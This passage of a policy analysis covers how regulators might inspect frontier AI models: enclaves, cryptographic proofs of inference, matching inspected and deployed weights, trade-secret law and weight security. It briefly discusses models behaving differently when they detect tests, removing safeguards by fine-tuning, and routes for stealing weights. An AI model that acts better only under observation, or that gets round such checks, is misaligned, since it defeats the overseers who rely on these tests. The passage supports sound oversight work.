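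Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation. *INTCC* (2026) argues that their security model is too rigid for work in which people need to change what they run. An examiner who finds a clue will want to write new code, and both sides will have to approve it. At the 2024 pace of about 27 minutes per experiment, excluding computing time, a hundred experiments would take about 45 hours. Approving a set of general tools once, and letting examiners combine them freely, would save most of that time but give the developer less control over each result.

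Enclaves also fail through ordinary programming mistakes. The security company Trail of Bits audited one that Meta had built to process private WhatsApp messages. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. For example, the enclave computed its hashes before reading a settings file, so an insider could have used that file to load malicious code and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta fixed the serious problems before launch. An AI regulator would need its own security engineers to look for similar problems, because a valid attestation would not reveal them.

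The enclave's location also affects security, because anyone with physical access can attack the hardware directly, and Trail of Bits warns that AMD's enclaves do not fully withstand advanced physical attacks. Whoever hosts the enclave is therefore better placed to extract what the other side has put in it, whether that is the regulator's tests or the developer's weights. Housing the machine with a third party would be fairer to both.

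### A proof that a stated model gave a stated answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. To make one, it usually divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one short code remains. When an examiner sends a prompt, the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The examiner can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

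Random tests can make checking a computation take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Computing C the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The examiner can instead pick a random list of numbers r and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 3n². If C is wrong, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, the check passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems use related checks for every step of the model. In a "zero-knowledge" proof, the examiner also learns nothing about the weights.

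Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, and proposed a much faster method that checks only randomly chosen parts of the computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers larger models and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove what a commercial service really runs.

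| System | Model | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds per run; 2.36 seconds to check | Slow even for a small model |
| Sampling method | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation; 3.4 MB per proof | Checks only parts of the computation |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the computing time; 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request | Does not hide the weights |
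| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | 71 to 93 times the time needed to read the text | By default, checks one token per window of 1,024 |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 seconds of GPU time | Tolerates a share of wrong computation |

Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that proofs like Sable's would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve, however, hides the weights.

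Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds slightly differently from one run to the next. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs would therefore apply to the answers customers get only if the developer served them the whole-number version.

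Song avoids that by accepting small rounding differences and checking random samples of the computation. But at the default setting, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work.

A more basic problem with proofs is that the developer runs the model and therefore sees every prompt a regulator tests. A proof also shows only which weights produced an answer, not whether those weights are safe. So proofs are a poor substitute for inspection, but they can help show that the model a regulator inspected is the one customers use.

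### Matching the inspected model to the one in use

Britain faced this problem with telephone equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened and funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of products for British networks. From 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the centre and published annual reports.

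The examiners could read Huawei's source code, but the equipment ran compiled code, which a program produces from the source. To check that the two matched, they tried to compile the source themselves and get a file identical to the one Huawei shipped. They struggled because Huawei's build process was complicated and inconsistent. In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term security risks. The access was still useful, because the examiners found serious defects, including 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library in one product. British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. The examiners later matched the code for some products, but by then the centre had spent years reviewing code without being able to show that customers were running it.

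Matching is easier for AI in one way, since weights need no compiling and two copies of a file have the same hash. But developers often serve a compressed version that stores each weight with fewer bits, and its hash differs from the original's. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) solve this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the two hashes. A second enclave runs the audit and ties the result to the compressed model's hash. A third checks that hash before running the model for customers and attaches a signed record to each answer.

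The prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave. The newer GPU measurements suggest the extra cost could now be a few per cent. The larger obstacle is that a developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a service, so the idea is plausible, but a regulator could not count on it in 2026.

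Spot checks would be cheaper than proving every answer. The developer would record a commitment to each answer and the model behind it, and the regulator would then pick some answers at random and demand proof that the recorded model produced them. The developer must not know which answers will be picked until it has committed to all of them, or it could cheat on the rest. If the developer secretly used a different model for a share f of its answers, n checks would catch at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 300, that is about 95%. Proving one answer in 100,000 at 50 times the normal cost would add only 0.05% to the developer's computing bill.

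Updates make matching harder, because a regulator cannot tell from a new hash whether the developer corrected a minor fault or gave the model a dangerous new skill. A developer could register the hash of each new version before using it, with a description of the change, and rerun a fixed set of secret tests in an enclave. The regulator would order a new inspection if the scores changed by more than an agreed amount. Commitments for cryptographic proofs take longer to compute than ordinary hashes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, for models of up to 13 billion. At the same rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take 34 to 39 hours after every update.

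A regulator's register should also cover the filters, standing instructions and tools around the weights, and every model the service may send a request to. Song's commitment covers hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token.

### One inspection from request to report

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a new model could help with biological weapons if somebody removed its safeguards, and whether the model behaves better when it detects a possible test. The procedure below adds white-box tests and matching to the seven steps that Trask and colleagues used.

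| Step | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The regulator names its questions, the operations it needs and the time they will take | The developer can object to a particular operation, and an independent official rules within days |
| Registration | The developer registers hashes of the weights, filters and standing instructions it plans to release | The regulator compares them with training and deployment records |
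| Rehearsal | Examiners write their tools on a mock model | Nobody handles the real weights or tests yet |
| Start-up | A third party starts the enclave | Each side supplies a fresh random number and checks the signed hashes itself |
| Approval | Both sides read the code, apart from blacked-out passages | Those passages can call only functions on the approved list |
| Loading | The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the examiners upload the encrypted tests | The program stops if the weights do not match the registered hash |
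| Testing | Examiners ask questions, read activations and suppress the model's recognition of tests | The log records the type and size of each operation, but not its content |
| Release | Scores and selected answers go to the regulator | A security officer removes anything that could reveal weights; the developer does not see the tests |
| Deletion | The enclave shuts down and its temporary keys disappear | Both sides receive a signed record of what ran |
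| Report | The regulator writes its findings | The developer can ask it to remove trade secrets, but cannot change the conclusions |

Answering the biology question requires fine-tuning, which neither the Google pilot nor the GLM-5.1 test attempted. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, and for a frontier model it would probably need many enclaves working together. Until someone shows that this works, the regulator would do better to fine-tune the model in an inspection room and accept that the developer may see some of the training examples. It could save its final test questions for the enclave and run them there on the fine-tuned weights, after registering the hash of those weights too.

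The party that starts the enclave can also turn it off, which is another reason not to give that job to the developer. A developer could stop tests that were going badly and blame a technical fault. The report should therefore list every interruption, along with the access the examiners had and any operation the developer refused. Readers need to know the access because a clean result from three days of queries means much less than one from three weeks with access to activations.

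## Trade secrets and the legal limits on compelled access

An examiner who leaves a developer's inspection room without the weights may still have learned much that a rival would pay for. American and European law let governments demand such information, but limit how they may ask for it and what they may do with it. American courts developed most of the American limits in disputes over pesticides, cigarettes and hotel registers, so applying them to frontier models involves some guesswork.

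### What a developer has to lose

The weights are the most valuable item, because whoever has them has a working model. The architecture (the number and size of the layers and how they connect) is worth less, since a rival who knew it would still have to train a model. The training recipe covers the order of the training stages, their settings, and the tasks and rewards used late in training. It also includes lessons from failed experiments, which can save a rival as much money as lessons from successful ones. The data mixture covers the proportions of code, mathematics, web pages and other material in the training data, and the methods for filtering it.

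Evaluation results are sensitive too, though they look harmless by comparison. Rivals can learn from unreleased models' scores which methods are working, and a record of how testers got past a safeguard would help an attacker do it again. Charnock and colleagues add that even high-level information about a company's security can be a risk once outsiders have it.

A regulator testing for dangerous abilities needs the evaluation results and some use of the weights, but it rarely needs the training recipe. It would need parts of the recipe to judge how quickly AI is speeding up a developer's research, as METR did at Anthropic.

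### Why secrecy matters more than copyright or patents

Copyright protects original expression, and an American appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be human. Copyright covers source code that people write, but an automated calculation produces the weights. Developers can argue that their engineers' choices shape the weights, so it is still unsettled whether copyright covers them. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta claimed copyright to get a download tool removed from the code-sharing site GitHub.

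A patent lasts about 20 years, but the applicant has to publish a description detailed enough for others to reproduce the invention. American courts also refuse patents on abstract mathematical ideas. Few developers would publish their training recipe in exchange for such uncertain protection.

Trade secrets do not have to be registered or published. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A closed model's weights easily meet this definition, but published weights, such as Llama 2's, do not. The Act treats independent discovery and reverse engineering as proper means. It is unclear whether this covers distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs. The company might call that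 reverse engineering, and the rival would point to terms of use that forbid it.

A trade secret can be shared with people who have a duty to keep it confidential. A developer's own engineers have that duty, and a regulator's staff can have it too. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses the property right by disclosing the secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. Officials should therefore come under that obligation before they see anything. If the weights leak onto a public website, the developer can sue whoever put them there but cannot make them secret again.

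The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not apply to otherwise lawful government activity, so a developer could not use it to stop an authorised inspection. It also protects employees who reveal a trade secret when reporting a suspected violation of the law to officials in confidence. A developer resisting an inspection would have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

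The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. It could not sell the pesticides without registration. Congress later allowed the EPA to publish much of this data and to rely on it when judging competitors' applications, and Monsanto sued.

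The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. To decide whether a regulation takes property, courts usually weigh the economic harm, the character of the government's action, and whether the action upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing. The Court decided Monsanto's case on the third factor, and what the company could reasonably expect depended on the law in force when it handed over the data.

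| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law at that time | Whether later disclosure could be a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Silent on disclosure of health and safety data | No, because nobody had promised confidentiality |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Monsanto could mark trade secrets, which the EPA could not publish or use for rivals' applications without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
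| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could publish most of the data, and could use it for rivals' applications after set periods | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to register |

Justice O'Connor would have treated publication of the oldest data as a taking too. The majority gave more weight to an express promise than to the secret's value. An AI statute that promised confidentiality would therefore give developers a property claim if the government later broke the promise, while without one they might have little basis for a claim.

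The Court also refused to stop the EPA from using the data, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards. That remedy suits pesticide data better than model weights, since paying the developer would not help other people whom a published model might endanger.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, ranked by quantity. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had tried to copy each other's products by chemical analysis and failed. They argued that a ranked list of ingredients would make copying much easier, and the state did not dispute this.

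A federal appeals court blocked the law. In the lead opinion in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), Judge Torruella weighed the same three factors as in *Monsanto*. The companies had some reason to expect secrecy, because neither the federal government nor any other state published complete ingredient lists by brand. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. Above all, the state would destroy the secrets entirely, and it had to show only that a benefit was possible. Texas already collected ranked ingredient lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential, and the companies had never challenged that law.

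Massachusetts replied that a company could keep its recipe secret by not selling there, just as Monsanto could have declined to register a pesticide. Torruella thought the choices differed because registration had given Monsanto a licence and, for new ingredients, a period in which rivals could not use its data. Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies only the chance to keep selling a legal product.

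The decision carries less weight than its result suggests, because the three judges split three ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) points out. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has since taken a different view of what counts as a benefit. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain certain price increases and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest calls for it. The judges held that access to a highly regulated market is a benefit much like Monsanto's registration. But the companies challenged the whole publication power before Oregon had used it, so they had to show that every use would be a taking. A company whose secret Oregon published could still sue.

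The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026), one question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack protected expectations in their trade secrets. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's view. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026) describes the request as a sign of interest. Morgan compares the Oregon law's effect to corporate espionage, and works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the law. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has filed a brief supporting the industry.

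### Three possible rules for frontier models

If Congress let government examiners study a model on the developer's premises and required them to keep what they learned confidential, the arrangement would resemble the Texas tobacco law. Rivals would learn nothing, so the developer would keep the competitive advantage that makes the secret valuable. Entering the premises could still be a taking, however. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court also said that health and safety inspections generally are not takings, particularly when they are a condition of a licence. An inspection rule would therefore be safest if it were a condition of something the developer wanted, such as permission to release the model.

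A rule that made developers deliver a copy of the weights would probably survive as well, as long as the government kept its promise to hold the copy in confidence. This resembles the situation from 1972 to 1978. A developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court required payment when the government took part of some farmers' raisin crop. But the farmers no longer had those raisins, whereas a developer would keep its own copy of the weights.

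If somebody stole the government's copy of a model's weights, the developer might receive no compensation. The Fifth Amendment covers what the government itself takes, so a hacker's theft would probably fall outside it, and negligence suits against the federal government face broad exceptions. The law would allow the regulator to add risk by holding a second copy, while the developer and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

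A rule requiring developers to publish their weights would be the hardest of the three to defend, because publication would destroy the secret completely, as in Massachusetts. Congress might avoid a taking for future models by announcing publication as a condition of a licence, since developers that then applied would know the terms. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, though, it would also matter whether AI counts as a highly regulated industry, and before 2026 it was hard to argue that it did. Developers of models already on sale had no such warning when they invested.

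Milder rules, which require only publication, are already being challenged in court. Since January 2026 California has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including for models released since 2022. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, objecting to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that the judge still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed.

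*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that a summary may not reveal much, because a developer with a novel way of filtering data can disclose that it filters the data without describing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. But Hattingh grants that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the public interest. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argues for public disclosure instead, because large technology companies control what everyone else can learn about these systems. Disclosure to regulators alone would not fully meet that objection, because researchers and customers would still have to take the regulator's word.

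Reporting rules also raise a First Amendment problem, because the government has limited power to make a company speak. Inspections largely avoid this problem, since an examiner who tests a model directly does not need the developer to say anything. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes commercial facts from opinions on political controversies. It upheld Oregon's requirement that drug companies explain their prices, but had earlier applied its strictest test to a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children. Under this distinction, a state could probably require a developer to report test scores, but might have trouble requiring its opinion on whether a model spreads harmful ideas.

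### What officials may release

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises the disclosure. They can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. In *Monsanto* the Court noted that the Act covers official decisions to publish as well as leaks by individuals. But it held that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, because Congress can authorise disclosure later.

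The Act generally does not cover outside contractors, who might do much of the technical work for an AI regulator. In 1978, Congress made it a crime for contractors, too, to wrongfully disclose pesticide data. It also barred the EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. An AI statute could copy both provisions.

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amounts individual shops received from food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that release would cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information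 is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

Weights and training recipes would easily qualify if the regulator gave that assurance. The regulator's own test results are less certain to qualify, because it would produce them itself rather than obtain them from the developer. Bank examination reports have their own exemption, and AI examination reports would probably need one too. The Freedom of Information Act permits but does not require an agency to withhold exempt records, so developers would still depend on the Trade Secrets Act, or a stricter law, to prevent voluntary release.

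### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule five to four, holding that a business must normally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before it faces punishment for refusing. The police could still use a subpoena, get a warrant, or act at once in an emergency.

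Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. Hotels did not qualify, although cities had long licensed them, because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A government could argue that frontier models do pose such a risk. Even then, it would have to show why warrantless inspections are necessary, and the law would have to limit their timing and scope.

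A regulator would do better not to rely on that exception. A quick independent ruling on the developer's objections, as in the inspection procedure described earlier, would probably satisfy *Patel* if it came before any penalty for refusing. The CFTC's 2015 proposal to inspect trading firms' source code on request did not provide for such a ruling. A short review would do little harm to a planned inspection, and the statute could let the regulator order the developer to preserve the weights and logs during it.

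### The European rules

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines trade secrets much as American law does. It does not override EU or national laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest, and it treats disclosure required by law as lawful. A developer therefore cannot refuse a valid request merely by calling the weights a trade secret. Authorities still have to keep what they receive confidential.

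Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who helps enforce the Act, including outside experts, to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, expressly including source code. It does not name weights, but its general wording should cover them. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their task, must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete them when they no longer need them. The American Trade Secrets Act contains none of these three requirements.

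The requirement of strict necessity also affects how deeply regulators can inspect a model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". If examiners could answer their question through an interface, the Commission would struggle to show that it needed a copy of the weights.

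Article 78 preserves the Directive's exceptions for journalism and for exposing wrongdoing, and it lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A developer that trusts the Commission might still worry about those regulators. If an EU institution broke the rules, the developer could claim damages under the EU treaties, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach and a resulting loss.

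### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by another member's companies as a condition of selling or using the software. The ban also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code". It would protect an American developer from such demands by Canada or Mexico, but not by the US government.

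An exception allows regulators and courts to obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Under the agreement, disclosing code to them should not harm its status as a trade secret. A Canadian inspection of one named model would fit this exception, but a rule requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling in Canada would fit much less well.

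The clause probably does not cover weights, which are separate from the source code. Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or getting a result. Those steps are in the code that runs the model, and the weights are numbers that the code uses. The clause covers an algorithm only where source code expresses it, even if, as a developer could argue, the code does nothing distinctive without the weights. Governments could settle the matter by naming weights in future agreements and including a clear exception for safety inspections. In 2023, the United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses in World Trade Organization talks to leave itself room to regulate technology.

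### Examiners who move between rivals

Suppose an examiner learns that one developer improved its model by discarding most of a certain kind of data. A few months later, the examiner asks a rival whether it has tried filtering that data more heavily. The question reveals the secret, even though the examiner has copied nothing and may not remember where the idea came from.

Trade secret law handles this poorly because it protects particular pieces of information and leaves people free to use their general skill and experience. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive preserves employees' right to use experience and skills they acquired honestly. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let a court bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows. A developer would have to prove that a specific secret had reached a rival, and the rival could say that its own engineers had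 thought of it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements and separation of duties. A regulator could assign separate teams to rival developers, but it would lose some of the benefit that bank supervisors get from comparing firms. As a compromise, a central group could compare test results from every developer while details of training recipes stay within each team.

A cooling-off period deals with examiners who leave to work for a developer. The one-year wait for senior bank examiners might be enough for AI, because much of what an examiner knows about a training recipe will be out of date by then. Paying examiners during the wait would make the rule less of a deterrent to recruits. The agency would also need separate teams for different developers, because a cooling-off period does not cover examiners who move from one inspection to the next while still working for the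 regulator.

### Governments that find another use

The EPA used Monsanto's data to assess competitors' products as well as Monsanto's own pesticides, which saved the competitors from repeating the research. Congress wanted to avoid duplicated work and encourage competition, and the Court accepted that as a public use. The Court also said that the Trade Secrets Act gave Monsanto no assurance against this kind of internal use.

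A government would face stronger temptations if it held a model's weights, because it could run the model for intelligence work or cyberattacks, or to avoid paying for it. Even without the weights, it could pass what inspectors learned to officials negotiating a contract with the developer, or to a company it wanted to help. The government could do all of this without the regulator publishing anything.

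A statute can limit the purposes for which officials may use the information they receive. American statistical agencies, for example, may use information collected under a pledge of confidentiality only for statistics, and officials who wilfully disclose it to someone not entitled to it face up to five years in prison. But a legislature can later remove such a limit. Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

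*Monsanto* offers developers some protection against such a reversal. If a statute guaranteed that inspectors would use a model only for oversight, a later law that allowed other uses could entitle the developer to compensation for material it had already handed over. The amount would be hard to calculate, especially if the government had run the model in secret and the developer had lost no identifiable customer. Congress could instead set a fixed sum for each unauthorised use and let an independent inspector check the logs.

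Damages for misuse help a developer only if it finds out about the misuse. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can see when somebody runs the model, even if it cannot read the prompts. If the government held a copy in its own building, the developer would have to rely on officials to report their own misuse.

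## The security risk of handing over weights

A government that holds a copy of a model's weights has to guard it as securely as the developer guards the original, because a thief needs to steal only one of them.

### Why stolen weights differ from other leaks

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can correct its own copy, but the thief's copy will keep working as before. After an ordinary leak, an organisation can repair some of the damage by changing passwords or fixing the flaw that has become public. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Attackers built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals and many other places. Microsoft had already released a fix, so computers with it installed were safe from that tool.

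A thief can also easily remove the safeguards, because the developer's outer filters are not part of the weights and light fine-tuning can undo trained refusals. Criminals already adapt models they can download legally. Hurel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a 2023 tool for writing malware and phishing emails. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a small public model, on data about malware. A stolen frontier model would give criminals a far more capable starting point.

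Theft of the weights also undermines a developer's reasons for thinking a release is safe. If tests cannot rule out that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer may rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Those safeguards protect the public only while nobody else has the weights. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that developers should therefore at least be able to keep out criminals, who might steal the weights and publish them.

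If a model's weights were stolen, the developer would lose sales and part of its technical lead, but most victims of an attack that used the model would have no connection to the company. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. A regulator has even less to lose financially, because it has no sales and might not have to compensate the developer.

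### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how different kinds of attacker might steal weights. A summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. These fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The categories include running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, bribing staff, breaking into buildings and tampering with equipment before delivery. Most of the attacks would work against any company with a valuable file.

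The study matched five security levels to five kinds of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
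| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Leading developers were at roughly SL3 in 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article. This outside estimate is hard to check because developers do not publish their level, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. If the estimate is right, a determined state could already steal weights from the companies that trained them. Competition makes this hard to fix. The blog post on safeguards argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to move faster.

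A regulator that wanted its own copy of the weights would need SL3 security just to match the developers, and would probably need more. If it held weights from several companies, one break-in could expose them all, so its store would be a more attractive target than any single developer's. Some governments have classified networks that may be safer than a developer's, but a new AI regulator would not automatically have access to one, and the Shadow Brokers obtained their tools from an agency that had such a network.

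### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel and colleagues consider the risks of many kinds of access, including deep access that leaves the weights with the developer. Their May 2026 report for RUSI draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google, whose models private evaluators might examine, supported the project. Because the report covers only private evaluators and researchers, its findings apply to regulators by analogy.

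The authors sort the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft, meaning that someone copies the weights or distils the model.
- Capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about the training methods to build something similar.
- Model manipulation, such as adding a backdoor.
- Safety bypass, in which someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure, such as leaving a folder open to the internet.
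- Credential compromise, in which an intruder uses an examiner's password or access key.
- Access persistence, where an account stays open after the work has ended.

They add weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible result of the other risks. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack easier but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

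| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Standing instructions and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
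| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that risk rises gradually from black-box to white-box access. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while queries and evaluation results carry the least. Evaluation results still get a "high" rating for accidental exposure because they can list the model's known weaknesses, so even a regulator that receives only written reports holds information worth stealing.

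The ratings are expert judgments, which the authors call indicative, and most of the incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. The matrix also combines types of access that a regulator would want to distinguish. "Internals, to read" covers both weights and activations, so the same "high" rating for theft applies to an examiner who could copy the whole weights file and to one who receives a few activations through a controlled interface. The matrix has no row for a copy on the examiner's own premises, which would be riskier than either.

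Some of the recommended protections would not carry over to a regulator. These include staff screening and contracts that make evaluators destroy data and report breaches. A developer can insist on these terms before it admits a private evaluator, but it cannot impose them on an official with a legal right to enter, so the statute would have to require them. The recommended technical protections, such as accounts that expire automatically and systems that block exports, work equally well whoever the examiner is.

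The project has Google's support but does not argue for keeping outsiders away. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event in May, reports that participants thought ordinary queries were no longer enough for advanced models. They wanted deeper access, in proportion to the test's purpose and the risk.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to outside researchers, who had to apply for approval. About a week later, anyone could download the full model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

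Checking applicants could not rule out a leak of LLaMA's weights, because each approved researcher received a file that could be copied in full, and a single careless or dishonest recipient could leak it. The leak probably did modest damage, since LLaMA was weaker than the best models of its day and Meta published the weights of its successor in July 2023. A regulator would share weights with far fewer people, but the weights it asked for would be more dangerous.

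According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. A developer can close an account that an intruder has used, but it cannot cut off access to weights that have been copied outside its systems.

### The break-in at the bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) learned of its email breach from Microsoft, which told the agency on February 11, 2025, about unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes. The OCC shut down the account the next day.

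By then the intruders had been inside for about 21 months. Fortune (2025) reported that they had access to roughly 150,000 emails, starting in May 2023, and had entered the mailboxes of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. The OCC first said the breach affected a "limited number" of accounts. In April it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work (OCC, 2025). Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

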